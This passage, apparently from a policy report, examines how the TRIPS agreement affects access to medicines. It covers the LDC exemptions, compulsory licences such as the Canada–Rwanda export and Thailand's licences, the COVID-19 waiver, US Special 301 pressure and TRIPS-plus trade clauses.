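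Moon suggested starting with one or two fields that matter to the recipients, such as farming or health. This would let both sides work out which skills and equipment are missing and make it easier to tell whether the incentives had worked. Money would still be needed, because companies have little commercial reason to invest in very small, poor markets. Governments would probably have to cover much of the cost and risk, which may be why they have been reluctant to define the duty more precisely.

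### The exemptions from TRIPS

The least developed countries have done much better with Article 66.1, which gave them ten years before they had to apply most of TRIPS. The basic rules against discriminating between countries and their nationals applied from the start. Under the same article, the Council "shall" extend the period when a least developed country makes a properly reasoned request.

The Council has done so three times, moving the deadline from January 2006 to July 2013, then July 2021 and then 1 July 2034. A separate exemption for medicines, which began after the 2001 ministerial meeting in Doha, originally ran until January 2016 and now lasts until 1 January 2033. A country loses both exemptions earlier if it leaves the UN list.

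These extensions required consent but no payment. Hold and Mercurio (2013) describe the second one as an acceptance of reality, since economic and administrative constraints had kept the least developed countries from making much progress with TRIPS. Rich countries would have gained little by refusing, because sales in these markets are small and many of the governments could not have enforced the rules. Technology transfer, by contrast, has to be paid for, and if no one pays, the existing situation continues.

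The exemptions also gave these countries a form of leverage, though one with no legal link to Article 66.2. They could delay stronger patent protection while the promised technology failed to arrive. Moon argued that without technology transfer it was hard to see why they should apply the parts of TRIPS that might harm them. Because they had not yet had to meet all their TRIPS obligations, the lack of technology transfer hurt them less than it otherwise would have.

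A country benefits from an exemption only if it can use it. Bangladesh stopped granting drug patents in 2008, and its manufacturers supply nearly all of the medicines it uses. Most of the other least developed countries had no comparable industry, and being allowed to copy a drug did not give them the knowledge to make it. Some did not use the exemption. For years, a regional patent office serving mainly French-speaking African countries, most of them least developed, granted drug patents that TRIPS did not require.

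Rich countries have also kept control of how long the exemptions last. In 2012 the least developed countries asked for a general exemption with no fixed end date, but Managing IP's *Least developed countries ask for more time for TRIPs* reports that they got one only until 2021. In 2020 they asked to keep the exemption for 12 years after leaving the UN list of least developed countries, and the TRIPS Council did not agree. Leaving the list also ends a country's claim to incentives under Article 66.2. A country that has begun to build industries that could use foreign technology may therefore lose the promised help just as it has to start enforcing patents.

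## Compulsory licensing after the Doha Declaration

Developing countries, except the least developed, had to allow drug patents by 2005. Their main protection against high prices was the compulsory licence, one of the few concessions on patents they had won in the Uruguay Round.

Article 31 of TRIPS sets the conditions for compulsory licences. A government must consider each licence on its merits. The applicant must usually first ask the patent owner for a licence on reasonable commercial terms, though the government can skip this step in a national emergency or for public, non-commercial use, such as supplying state hospitals. The compulsory licence can't be exclusive, so the patent owner can keep selling its own version. The owner must also receive "adequate remuneration" that reflects the economic value of the licence, and can ask a court or other independent authority to review both the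 licence and the payment.

Article 31(f) also requires production under the licence to be mainly for the home market. This was no great obstacle for Brazil or India, which had large drug industries. A country without drug factories could license imports, but a manufacturer abroad still had to make the drug. If the drug was patented there too, the manufacturer needed a second licence and could export only the smaller part of what it made. For years Indian companies supplied countries without factories, because they could copy new drugs and export as much as they liked. Once India had to grant patents on medicines, those countries risked losing their main source of cheap copies.

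### The Doha Declaration

The AIDS epidemic made this urgent. *A one-time-only combination* (Weber and Mills, 2010) reports that combination treatment for HIV cost between $10,000 and $15,000 a year when it was introduced, and that in 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for about $350. Drug companies had meanwhile sued South Africa over a law meant to make medicines cheaper. After the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, the United States threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, and Bayer gave the government a large discount. After that, it was harder for American officials to tell countries with millions of HIV patients not to do the same.

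WTO ministers met in Doha that November and adopted the *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001). They agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" governments from protecting public health. They also confirmed that each government may choose its own grounds for granting a compulsory licence and decide what counts as a national emergency.

Most of this restated rights that governments already had. The South Centre (2021) argues that the declaration nevertheless counts as a "subsequent agreement" to TRIPS, which treaty interpreters must take into account. The declaration also gave governments something to cite when they assured suppliers that a sale was legal. *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities* (‘t Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues, 2018) describes how patent owners had threatened to sue agencies that supplied generic HIV drugs in sub-Saharan Africa.

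Ministers left the problem of countries without drug factories to the TRIPS Council, telling it to find an "expeditious solution" before the end of 2002. Members agreed on a solution eight months late, on 30 August 2003. They first adopted it as a waiver and later turned it into Article 31bis, which took effect in 2017 and is still the only amendment to TRIPS.

### How the export system works

The importing country must first notify the TRIPS Council which drug it needs and how much it expects to need. A least developed country can do this straight away, but any other country must also declare that it intends to use the system and establish that it cannot make enough of the drug itself. If the drug is patented in the importing country, the government must grant its own compulsory licence, unless it is a least developed country relying on its exemption. The WTO posts the notification on its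 website but cannot reject it.

The government of a country with a willing manufacturer then grants an export licence. The manufacturer may make only the amount the importing country needs, and must export all of it. To discourage smuggling into richer markets, it must label the product as made under the system and, where this is feasible and doesn't add much to the price, give it distinctive packaging, colour or shape. Before shipping, it must post the quantities and distinguishing features online. The exporting government notifies the Council of the licence and its conditions, and the importing government takes reasonable steps to prevent resale abroad.

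Under Article 31bis, the patent owner is paid once, in the exporting country, and the amount depends on the drug's value to the importing country. This should keep royalties low when the buyer is poor. The article also bars "non-violation" complaints against measures taken under the system, a protection that ordinary compulsory licences lost in March 2026.

Canada, Japan, the United States, the European Union and several other rich members declared that they would not import under the system. This reassured companies worried about their best markets, but it also meant that these countries could not import under it in an emergency of their own.

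### Canada and Rwanda

The system has produced one completed export, of an HIV drug from Canada to Rwanda. Canada passed a law to implement the 2003 decision in May 2004 and added conditions that the WTO had not required. A manufacturer could export only drugs on an official list, to which only the federal cabinet could add. It had to spend 30 days seeking a voluntary licence from the patent owners, even in an emergency, and get the drug approved by Health Canada, the national regulator, although nobody in Canada would take it. The export licence lasted two years and fixed a maximum quantity. If the generic cost at least 25 percent of the Canadian brand price, the patent owner could ask a court to review the licence on the ground that it was commercial. According to Weber and Mills, the only addition campaigners liked was a royalty formula that set lower payments for poorer importing countries.

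In December 2004 Apotex, Canada's largest generic drug company, agreed to make a tablet combining three HIV drugs. The cabinet added the tablet to the list in September 2005, and Health Canada approved it in mid-2006. For the next year, the tablet had no buyer. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, had tried to persuade several governments to use the system, but none agreed until the Clinton Foundation led Apotex to Rwanda.

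On 13 July 2007 Apotex asked three companies for permission to use their patents. Rwanda notified the WTO on 17 July, according to *Canadian-made Drugs for Rwanda* (Hestermeyer, 2007), and said it would not enforce any patents on the drug. Some of the patent owners were willing to cooperate, but Apotex could not agree terms with all of them, and it applied for a compulsory licence on 4 September. The Canadian Intellectual Property Office's *Authorization under Section 21.04 of the Patent Act* (2007), granted on 19 September, allowed Apotex to use nine patents to make 15.6 million tablets over two years.

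Apotex still had to win the order through a public tender, which Rwanda opened in October 2007. It won in May 2008 at 19.5 US cents a tablet. The separate brand-name drugs would have cost about $6 a dose, according to BioSpace's *Apotex Corp. Receives Final Tender Approval From Rwanda For Vital AIDS Drug*. The year before, an Apotex spokesperson had said each tablet cost about 40 cents to make, according to KFF Health News' *GSK Gives Consent to Canadian Drug Company To Manufacture Generic Antiretroviral*. Apotex had offered to charge only for the ingredients, so it probably lost money on the sale.

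It shipped 6,785,000 tablets in September 2008 and 7,628,000 in September 2009. At two tablets a day, the two shipments were enough to treat almost 20,000 people for a year, at about $142 per person.

Canada considered this a success. In an October 2010 statement to the TRIPS Council, which KEI published, it said that its export procedures had taken just over two months of a three-and-a-half-year project, and that Apotex had spent the rest of the time developing the drug, looking for a customer, competing for the tender and manufacturing the tablets. But Canada counted only from when Rwanda came forward. This leaves out the wait for the cabinet to list the drug, and about six months that Apotex says it spent in informal talks with patent owners.

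Canada was right that the system had few customers, which Weber and Mills blame mainly on fear. Governments told MSF that they did not want to identify themselves because of pressure from drug companies and the World Bank, but the system cannot start until a government does so publicly. An Apotex spokesperson complained that poor countries had to "navigate the First World's legal nightmare".

Another explanation is that countries like Rwanda could buy the drugs elsewhere. MSF pointed out at the time that Rwanda was already importing the same combination from India (Intellectual Property Watch, *Canada EU acting on public health exceptions to WTO IP law*, 2007). Apotex's drug was also more expensive than comparable Indian generics (Beall and Kuhn, *Trends in Compulsory Licensing of Pharmaceuticals Since the Doha Declaration*, 2012). The shipment therefore showed that the system could deliver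 a drug, but not that it could deliver one that was otherwise unavailable to a country.

Apotex said it would not use the Canadian law again, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Last Cheaper AIDS Medicines For Rwanda Under WTO* (2009). Most generic companies have shareholders who would object to years of legal work for a sale at or below cost. Bills before Parliament in 2009 would have replaced the separate licence for each country and order with a single licence, but they never became law.

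In 2021, Bolivia notified the WTO that it needed 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, which a small Canadian company, Biolyse, had offered to make. Under the old law, Canada could not grant the licence because COVID-19 vaccines were not on its list. Earlier requests to export the leukaemia drug imatinib and the influenza drug oseltamivir had also failed. A licence would have let Biolyse use the patents, but it would not have given the company access to Johnson & Johnson's cell lines or manufacturing methods.

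In *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*, Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues (2026) found no other attempts to use the export system between 2001 and 2024. They attribute this partly to its complexity and partly to an easier alternative, in which a government issues an ordinary compulsory licence and imports from a country where the drug has no patent. But this works only while a company makes the drug in such a country, and Indian patents now cover many newer medicines.

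### Licences in Brazil, India and Colombia

Brazil took the easier route in 2007, when it issued a compulsory licence for efavirenz, an HIV drug that 38 percent of its AIDS patients were taking. The American company Merck charged $1.59 a tablet. According to the health minister, Merck offered a discount of only 2 percent in seven meetings, then raised it to 30 percent, or $1.11 a tablet, after the government began preparing a licence. Brazil could buy a generic for $0.45. *Brazil Sanctions Compulsory License on Efavirenz* (2007), a bulletin from the campaign group Third World Network, puts the drug's yearly cost per patient at $580 from Merck and about $165 from generic suppliers. The government expected to save about $237 million by 2012.

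The Câmara dos Deputados' *Decreto nº 6.108, de 4 de maio de 2007* (2007) sets out the licence, which gave Merck a royalty of 1.5 percent of the generic's price, or less than one cent a tablet. The licence ran for five years, and Brazil renewed it for another five in 2012. The decree also obliged Merck to give the health ministry all the information it needed to reproduce the drug, a duty that Article 66.2 of TRIPS does not put on companies.

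India granted its first compulsory licence under its new patent law in March 2012, for the cancer drug sorafenib, which Bayer sold as Nexavar. Bayer charged about 280,000 rupees (then about $5,600) for a month's supply. According to BioCentury's *India grants compulsory license for Nexavar*, the Patent Office let the Indian company Natco sell a generic for no more than 8,880 rupees ($177) a month. Natco had to pay Bayer a 6 percent royalty, make the drug in India and give it free to at least 600 needy patients a year.

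The price cap was 97 percent below Bayer's price, but that figure exaggerates what the licence achieved because a cheaper generic was already on sale. Cipla was selling it for 27,960 rupees while Bayer sued for infringement, according to a case summary by UNCTAD (2020), the UN's trade and development body. The cap was 68 percent below Cipla's price, and the licence also gave patients a supply that Bayer could not stop by winning its lawsuit against Cipla. An appeal board upheld the licence in March 2013 and raised the royalty to 7 percent. Bayer challenged that ruling in the Bombay High Court (2014) and lost.

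Colombia granted its first compulsory licence in April 2024, for the HIV drug dolutegravir, after beginning the process in 2023. Many poorer countries could already buy generic dolutegravir through the Medicines Patent Pool, a body founded in 2010 that persuades patent owners to license generic companies voluntarily. Patent owners often leave upper-middle-income countries out of these deals because those markets are more profitable. But as Dunn and colleagues point out, the Pool's licences let generic companies supply an excluded country if that country issues a compulsory licence. Colombia therefore did not need a domestic manufacturer or the export system.

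They also count an Indian case from 2025 as a compulsory licence. It concerned risdiplam, a very expensive treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, a rare muscle-wasting disease. A court refused to stop a generic company from offering the drug while the patent owner's infringement suit continued. Calling this a compulsory licence uses the term loosely, because no government had licensed the company, but the effect for patients was similar.

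### Why the counts differ

Beall and Kuhn looked for every case from 1995 to June 2011 in which a government granted or publicly considered a compulsory licence for a medicine. They found 24 episodes in 17 countries, and only half of them ended in a licence. Upper-middle-income countries accounted for 13 of the episodes and least developed countries for three. This suggested that the Doha Declaration had made little difference to the countries it was supposed to help most.

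Six years later, 't Hoen and colleagues reported 176 possible uses of TRIPS flexibilities and related measures by 89 countries between 2001 and 2016. That total is not comparable with 24 because it includes 40 uses of the exemption for least developed countries and 32 cases in which governments used no patent flexibility. In 26 of these 32, a government told a supplier that the country had no relevant patent, which was true only four times. Beall and Kuhn's 12 licences should instead be compared with the 81 compulsory licences that governments put into effect.

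The two studies covered different years and counted differently. Beall and Kuhn sometimes treated a licence for several drugs as one episode, and they left out requests that had no government support. But the studies differed mainly in their sources. Beall and Kuhn began with news archives, while 't Hoen and her co-authors had spent years collecting documents from governments and the agencies that buy medicines. Many licences were just letters from a health ministry authorising a supplier to deliver a generic HIV drug for government use. The supplier shipped the drug, and no newspaper reported it.

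The larger count changes the explanation for why governments hesitated. Weber and Mills had argued that developing countries feared retaliation, and cited a count of fewer than 12 countries that had licensed medicines for domestic use by the end of 2008. The procurement records show that many governments were willing to license drugs if they could do it quietly. They can't do that under the export system, because the buyer's name and order are published on the WTO website.

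Quietness was probably only one of the reasons these licences succeeded. Most were for HIV drugs, and their use peaked between 2004 and 2008, when donors were paying for treatment and the Global Fund, a major funder of HIV programmes, was encouraging governments to use the flexibilities. Indian companies could supply the drugs, and patent owners were under heavy public pressure not to object. Few of these conditions hold for cancer drugs.

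In the newest count, Dunn and colleagues identified 149 cases between 2001 and 2024 in which someone requested, announced or granted a compulsory licence. Of these, 91 led to a licence. Governments granted about 70 percent of the licences considered up to 2016, but only a third of the 36 considered since then, with another quarter still pending. High-income countries accounted for 54 percent of cases in the decade to 2024, up from 15 percent in the decade before. Some of the decline is good news, since the Medicines Patent Pool has made many HIV licences unnecessary. But few companies offer voluntary licences for cancer or other chronic diseases.

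None of these studies measured how many people got a drug they would otherwise have gone without. A licence can count as executed even if the government never buys anything under it. Patents also weren't always the obstacle. In a 2004 study that Beall and Kuhn cite, Amir Attaran paired essential medicines with developing countries and found patents in only 1.4 percent of the pairs he examined. HIV drugs were the main exception. The figure is low partly because most essential medicines were old, so it may understate the problem for newer ones.

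### Discounts won by threatening a licence

Supporters of compulsory licensing argue that the number of licences issued understates its value, because a company may cut its price to avoid one. Brazil is their best example. In August 2001 its health minister announced a licence for the HIV drug nelfinavir and called it off the same day, after Roche agreed to a 40 percent cut. Another threat helped Brazil obtain an average cut of about 37 percent on five HIV drugs in January 2004. In 2005 Abbott agreed to lower the price of Kaletra, another HIV drug, from $1.17 to $0.63 a capsule. A 2022 systematic review, *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines*, covers studies that found both threatened and actual licences lowered prices in Brazil.

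The effect also appears outside Brazil. Of the 49 cases in which Dunn and colleagues found that no compulsory licence resulted, 23 ended because the patent owner offered a discount (14 cases), a voluntary licence (eight) or a donation (one). It is hard to know how much of this the threat of a compulsory licence caused, since competition among generic companies was already lowering the prices of HIV drugs, and companies and governments rarely publish the details of their deals.

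Threatening a compulsory licence also tends to lower a drug's price less than issuing one. Merck's best offer for efavirenz cut the price of a tablet by 48 cents, and buying the generic instead saved another 66 cents. Brazil could make a believable threat because it had a large market, a capable health ministry and state laboratories that could make drugs. A small country with no manufacturer and no willing foreign supplier has much less bargaining power. Campaigners and patient groups have even less. Governments considered 32 licences at their request and granted three, and another eight cases ended in a discount or donation.

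### The COVID-19 waiver

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked WTO members to suspend patents, copyrights, industrial designs and trade secrets on products used against COVID-19 until most of the world was immune. Manufacturers would then not need a separate licence for each patent in each country. More than 60 governments eventually sponsored the proposal. The United States supported a waiver for vaccines in May 2021, but the European Union, Britain and Switzerland said the existing flexibilities were enough.

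The decision ministers adopted on 17 June 2022 was much narrower, covering only vaccines and dealing almost entirely with patents. For five years, a developing country could license a COVID-19 vaccine without first approaching the patent owner, and could export any share of the production to other developing countries. The decision therefore lifted the home-market rule without most of the paperwork of Article 31bis, and governments could notify the WTO after granting the licence. China, which had one of the world's largest vaccine industries, had said it would not use the decision.

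No government had reported using the decision by the time ministers met in Abu Dhabi in early 2024. Opponents of the original 2020 proposal could argue that patents had never been the main obstacle. Supporters could reply that the decision came 20 months after they asked for it, when vaccines were no longer scarce, and did not cover the trade secrets that a manufacturer needs. Both may be right about the decision, but its failure is poor evidence about the original proposal, which nobody tried. Suspending trade secret protection might not have been enough either, because it would not have forced companies to teach their methods to competitors.

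The waiver might have been more useful for treatments. An antiviral pill is much easier to copy than a vaccine, and Pfizer's voluntary licence for its pill Paxlovid left out many middle-income countries. The 2022 decision gave members six months to decide whether to include tests and treatments, but they missed the deadline and extended it. The United States asked its International Trade Commission to study the question, and Medicines Law & Policy's *Submission for US International Trade Commission* (2023) supplied evidence on how countries had used compulsory licences. The Commission's report, published in October 2023, recommended neither course. Members still disagreed about tests and treatments in Abu Dhabi, where ministers did not extend the decision to them. The decision expires in June 2027.

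## Trade retaliation and TRIPS-plus agreements

The Doha Declaration confirmed that governments could license patented medicines, but drug companies could still sue a government or withdraw their products, and the United States could still threaten a country's exports. The United States also negotiated trade agreements in which its partners accepted stricter intellectual property rules than TRIPS requires, usually called TRIPS-plus rules.

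### The lawsuit over South Africa's medicines law

A 1997 South African law allowed the health minister to import a patented drug from a country where the patent holder sold it for less, a practice called parallel importing. In February 1998 the local drug industry association and about 40 companies sued to stop the law. They argued that its broad wording let the minister override any drug patent, in breach of the constitution and TRIPS. The government replied that TRIPS leaves each country free to allow parallel imports.

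At first the United States took the companies' side. In 1998 it put South Africa on a watch list and withheld tariff preferences the country had requested. AIDS activists then disrupted Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign events, and by the end of 1999 the United States had removed South Africa from the list. In May 2000 President Bill Clinton ordered US officials not to press sub-Saharan African governments to abandon HIV drug policies that complied with TRIPS.

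The companies did not drop the case until April 2001, under worldwide criticism. The suit had kept the law from taking effect for three years, and because no court ruled on the law, the case set no precedent for other governments. It is hard to say how many patients the delay harmed, because President Thabo Mbeki's government doubted that HIV caused AIDS and did not begin a national HIV treatment programme until 2004.

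### The Special 301 list

The watch list comes from a 1988 change to American trade law known as Special 301. Every year the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) reviews how other countries protect intellectual property and sorts the ones it criticises into three groups. USTR's *2026 Special 301 Report* (2026) puts 19 trading partners on the Watch List and six on the Priority Watch List, and names Vietnam a Priority Foreign Country, the worst category. USTR then has 30 days to decide whether to investigate Vietnam under Section 301, the law behind the 1988 tariffs on Brazil. The two watch lists carry no automatic penalty, but a country that spends a year on the Priority Watch List gets an action plan with benchmarks.

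A country can follow every WTO rule and still be put on the list, because under the American statute, protection may be inadequate even where it complies with TRIPS. USTR has repeatedly used the report to criticise rules on compulsory licences. Infojustice, an American University website, has collected extracts that include complaints about India, Indonesia and Turkey.

### Thailand's seven licences

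Thailand introduced universal public health insurance in 2002, and a year later promised HIV treatment to everyone who needed it. In 2004 and 2005, its health ministry tried and failed to persuade Merck to lower the price of the HIV drug efavirenz. *Government use licenses in Thailand* (Wibulpolprasert, Chokevivat and colleagues, 2011), co-written by two officials who worked on the licences, reports that a government committee proposed a licence for efavirenz in 2006, but the health minister knew little about drug patents and left it pending. The military government that took power that September appointed a new minister, Mongkol Na Songkhla, who approved it in November.

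In January 2007 Thailand issued compulsory licences for Abbott's HIV drug Kaletra and the heart drug clopidogrel, and a year later for four cancer drugs. These licences allowed the government to supply generics to patients in its insurance schemes. The patent owners could still charge full price to everyone else, including the many foreigners who came to Thailand for treatment.

Merck had charged about 1,400 baht (around $40) a month for efavirenz, and the first Indian generic cost about half as much. Abbott had charged about $2,200 a year for Kaletra, and in April 2007 it offered Thailand and more than 40 other countries a price of $1,000. The Thai ministry wanted prices no more than 5 percent above the generic ones. Every company offered a discount or wider access, but only Novartis offered enough. The ministry suspended the licence for its cancer drug imatinib after the company agreed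 to give the drug free to patients with a household income below 1.7 million baht a year.

Yamabhai, Mohara and colleagues (2011), in a companion paper of the same name, estimated that the licences would give 84,158 more patients access to the seven drugs over five years. They put the health gain at 12,493 quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. Nearly half of these patients took clopidogrel, which gave each of them the equivalent of about three more weeks of healthy life than aspirin alone.

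These are mostly projections, and they came from a research programme inside the ministry that issued the licences. None of the generic cancer drugs had reached Thailand when the researchers stopped collecting data in September 2008. They assumed that all cancer patients would have access from January 2009, and acknowledged that this probably overstated the benefit. Generic efavirenz arrived a month after its licence, but generic versions of Kaletra and clopidogrel took a year and 20 months, partly because patent owners threatened to sue. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines* summarises another Thai study, which estimated that the policy could save the government about $370 million over five years.

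### What was retaliation and what was coincidence

In March 2007 Abbott openly retaliated against Thailand by withdrawing its applications to sell seven new drugs there, including a heat-stable version of Kaletra. According to aidsmap's *Abbott to withhold new drugs from Thailand in retaliation*, a company spokesman said that Thailand had ignored the patent system, adding, "we have elected not to introduce new medicines there". Abbott also complained that nobody had tried to negotiate first. Thai officials said they had been seeking lower prices from patent owners since 2005, and TRIPS did not require them to negotiate for government use.

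In May Abbott offered Thailand the new version of Kaletra at a reduced price if it would keep generics out, but they did not agree. Thailand registered an Indian generic of the new version in October, according to KFF Health News' *Thai HIV/AIDS Advocates To Ask Administrative Court for Review of Ruling*. In December a Thai competition panel found that Abbott had broken no law, because the drug's sales were too small to dominate the market. A company has no general duty to sell its products in every country, so the Thai government had little legal recourse.

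The American response is harder to interpret. On 30 April 2007 USTR moved Thailand up to the Priority Watch List. It added no other country to the list that year. USTR (2007) acknowledged that WTO rules allow compulsory licences, but objected to "the lack of transparency and due process" in Thailand. It also repeated older complaints about Thai intellectual property protection, including delays in granting patents.

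That day, American officials told the head of Thailand's intellectual property department that the compulsory licences were "not the deciding factor" in the downgrade. She answered that raids and arrests had increased in 2006 and that she could see no other deterioration that would justify the downgrade (US Embassy Bangkok cable, *Special 301 Results Controversial, CL's Blamed for Downgrade*, 2007). She seems to have been right that the licences mattered, since USTR presented them as a new problem in addition to longstanding ones.

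Brazil's treatment suggests that issuing a compulsory licence was not enough on its own to put a country on USTR's Priority Watch List. USTR moved Brazil down to the Watch List on the same day it moved Thailand up to the Priority Watch List. Brazil licensed efavirenz four days later and was still on the lower list in 2008. But Brazil had issued one licence after a series of meetings with Merck, whereas Thailand had issued three in about two months. Thailand remained on the Priority Watch List until December 2017, and USTR (2026) still had it on the Watch List.

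On 1 July 2007 Thailand also lost duty-free access to the American market for gold jewellery, a plastic used in bottles, and flat-screen televisions. The access came from the Generalized System of Preferences, an American programme for developing countries. The timing was probably a coincidence, though many accounts treat the loss as punishment for the licences.

The programme capped each country's duty-free exports of any one product, at $125 million in 2006. American figures put Thai sales that year at $134 million for the plastic and $148 million for the televisions. Thai jewellery was far above the cap, at $700 million, and had been exempt under a waiver. In December 2006 Congress told the president to revoke older waivers for very large exporters. USTR's *Bush Administration Completes 2006 Annual Review of GSP Program* (2007) announced that India had also lost its waiver for gold jewellery,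 on sales of $2.2 billion, and that Brazil, the Philippines and Venezuela had lost waivers for other goods. In the same review Thailand won a new waiver for bus and truck tyres, which the United States would be unlikely to grant to a country it was punishing. The open complaints about intellectual property in that review concerned Lebanon, Russia and Uzbekistan.

Yamabhai and colleagues found no evidence connecting the lost preferences to the licences. They calculated that American importers paid an extra $30.8 million in tariffs over the next year. Thai exports of the three products to the United States fell by $388 million, while those to the rest of the world rose by $521 million. The tariffs may not explain all of the fall, since Thai television exports fell much more elsewhere than in the United States.

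Fear of retaliation could still deter other governments. Thai newspapers had predicted that the country would lose its trade preferences, and commerce officials were worried even after the American ambassador said that the watch list would not affect the preferences. When Thailand did lose some of them two months later, another health minister considering a licence could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the Thai licences were the reason. Thailand could withstand the pressure because it had a large and varied export economy, a state drug manufacturer and an active patients' movement. Later Thai ministers reviewed the licences but did not revoke them, and no government challenged them at the WTO.

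### How TRIPS-plus clauses work

Talks on a free trade agreement between Thailand and the United States stalled in 2006. If they had succeeded, Thailand would probably have had to accept at least some of the rules that the United States had obtained from other countries.

Data exclusivity stops generic companies, for a fixed period, from relying on the trials that the original maker used to show regulators that its drug is safe and works. Without it, a generic company normally has to show only that its copy behaves in the body like the original. The period in US agreements is usually at least five years from approval. TRIPS obliges governments to protect trial data from "unfair commercial use", but sets no period. A generic company could run its own trials, but they would be expensive, and some patients in them might have to go without a treatment that doctors already knew worked. Data exclusivity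 also applies to drugs that have no patent.

Patent-term extensions lengthen a patent beyond 20 years to make up for delays at the patent office or the drug regulator. Patent linkage requires the regulator to check for patents before it approves a generic, and in its strict form forbids approval until those patents expire. The owner of a weak patent can then keep a competitor out without first defending the patent in court.

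A few agreements also limit compulsory licensing directly. The US–Jordan agreement, signed in 2000, allows it only to correct anti-competitive conduct, for public non-commercial use or emergencies, or when the patent owner does not supply the market. The Doha Declaration of 2001 said governments could choose their own grounds. Most later US agreements with developing countries have no such list, but data exclusivity can have a similar effect because a compulsory licence overrides only the patent.

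Romania considered licensing the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir in 2016. European Union law barred other companies from relying on the original trial data for eight years after the drug's approval in January 2014, and from selling a generic for another two years. A company with a Romanian licence would therefore have had to run its own trials or wait until 2024. The EU chose this rule for itself, but trade agreements have put similar rules into the laws of much poorer countries.

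These concessions also benefit companies from countries outside the trade agreement. If a WTO member gives an advantage to one country's patent owners, TRIPS requires it to give the same advantage to those of every other member, with no general exception for new trade agreements. If Guatemala grants American companies five years of data exclusivity, Swiss and Japanese companies get it as well. In return, Guatemala receives tariff cuts only from the United States, and these lose value whenever the United States offers the same terms to one of Guatemala's competitors.

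### Effects on prices and generic competition

There is little evidence on the effects of these clauses. *Impacts of intellectual property provisions in trade treaties on access to medicine*, a 2019 systematic review, found only seven studies that measured effects after the rules took effect, and some of those concerned TRIPS itself.

Jordan is the most studied case. Oxfam's *All costs, no benefits* (2007) looked at 103 medicines that companies had launched there since 2001 without patent protection, and found that at least 79 percent had no generic competitor, which it attributed to data exclusivity. *The price of medicines in Jordan* (Abbott and colleagues, 2012) compared the prices and sales of 46 medicines before and after the US agreement, and estimated that delays to generics cost Jordanian consumers about $18 million in 2004. Neither study compared Jordan with similar countries that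 had no such agreement. Jordan also joined the WTO in 2000, so the effects of the two sets of rules are difficult to separate.

Shaffer and Brenner's *A Trade Agreement's Impact on Access to Generic Drugs* (2009) compared what public buyers in Guatemala paid between 2005 and 2007 for drugs with data exclusivity and for equivalents without it. The protected drugs cost more, and the rules had removed some cheaper generics from the market and kept others out. Some of the protected drugs were due to face generic competition sooner in the United States than in Guatemala. The price gap is weaker evidence than the removals, because protected drugs are usually newer and might have cost more anyway.

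Two larger studies are more favourable to patents. Duggan and colleagues studied India after 2005 and found that patents raised the average price of the affected drugs by only 3 to 6 percent, with little change in the quantity sold. Kyle and Qian compared drug launches, prices and sales in 60 countries between 2000 and 2013. They found that patented drugs were more expensive, but that companies were unlikely to launch a new drug in a country where it had no patent.

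Kyle and Qian's result weakens Oxfam's argument, because some of the Jordanian drugs might have had no generic competitor anyway. But both studies measured the effects of ordinary patents under TRIPS, when governments could still control prices and issue compulsory licences. They do not show that adding data exclusivity or longer patents would cost as little.

### What countries received in return

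Governments signed these agreements mainly to sell more to the United States. Thailand's jewellery exporters had learned how easily Washington could withdraw a tariff preference. A trade agreement made duty-free access a treaty right. American imports from Jordan grew from about $73 million in 2000 to almost $1.3 billion in 2005. Most of these imports were clothing from special industrial zones that already had duty-free access under an earlier arrangement, so the free trade agreement accounts for only part of the increase.

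American officials also argue that the agreements leave enough room for health policy. USTR's *Special 301 Report* (2007) cites assurances in several of them that the intellectual property chapter does not prevent a government from protecting public health, including by using the WTO's export system for medicines. These assurances would help a government defend a compulsory licence, but it is less clear that they would let its regulator ignore data exclusivity.

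Congress made more definite changes after the Democrats won control in the 2006 elections. In May 2007, Democratic leaders reached a deal with the Bush administration that softened the pending agreements with Peru, Colombia and Panama. Patent-term extensions for medicines and strict patent linkage became optional. If one of these countries approved a drug within six months, its period of data exclusivity could start from the earlier American approval, so generics would not arrive years later than in the United States. The deal also added an explicit public health exception to data exclusivity. Jordan, Morocco and the Central American countries had signed earlier and kept the stricter terms.

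The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve Pacific countries, contained rules on data exclusivity and longer patents for medicines. When the United States withdrew in 2017, the other eleven suspended those rules and kept most of the rest of the agreement, which suggests that the United States had wanted the medicine rules most. *The potential impact of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2024) considers what joining the revised pact would mean for Thailand. Thailand could still issue compulsory licences, but a drug company might challenge one before an investment tribunal. No company had challenged a compulsory licence this way, although Eli Lilly had challenged Canadian patent rulings before such a tribunal and lost.

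### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the United States announced higher tariffs on most of its trading partners, then negotiated with them one by one. That October, Malaysia signed an agreement that set the tariff on its exports at 19 percent instead of 25 and exempted some goods, including certain generic medicines. The general American tariff had been far lower before 2025, so Malaysia made concessions mainly to limit a new increase. Brazil had been in a similar position in the 1980s.

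The text, published by the American Presidency Project, requires Malaysia to "provide a robust standard of protection for intellectual property" and effective civil, criminal and border enforcement. An annex commits Malaysia to implement eight intellectual property treaties fully and ratify five more within two years, according to *The US–Malaysia Agreement*, a summary by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent. The intellectual property article does not mention data exclusivity, patent terms or compulsory licences.

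The word "robust" is as vague as the promise of technology transfer in Article 66.2 of TRIPS, and the vagueness again favours the richer country. The United States can decide whether Malaysia's intellectual property protection is robust and raise its tariffs if it is dissatisfied.

Guatemala and El Salvador accepted nearly identical wording on enforcement in 2026. Both already had data exclusivity under the 2004 Central American agreement. El Salvador must also ask its legislature to approve joining four more treaties within two years, including one on patent procedures. The Special 301 Report carries no automatic penalty, but its complaints became part of tariff negotiations. In the White House's *Joint Statement on Framework for United States-Guatemala Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), Guatemala promised to take steps to resolve many of them.

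Argentina made the most significant change for medicines. TRIPS does not define what makes an invention new or inventive, and Argentina had used this freedom to reject whole categories of pharmaceutical patents that other countries allow. It promised in November 2025 to address American complaints about its patent criteria, signed an agreement in February 2026 and repealed the restrictions in March. USTR moved Argentina down to the Watch List in April. More patents could delay generics there, even though the country can still issue compulsory licences.

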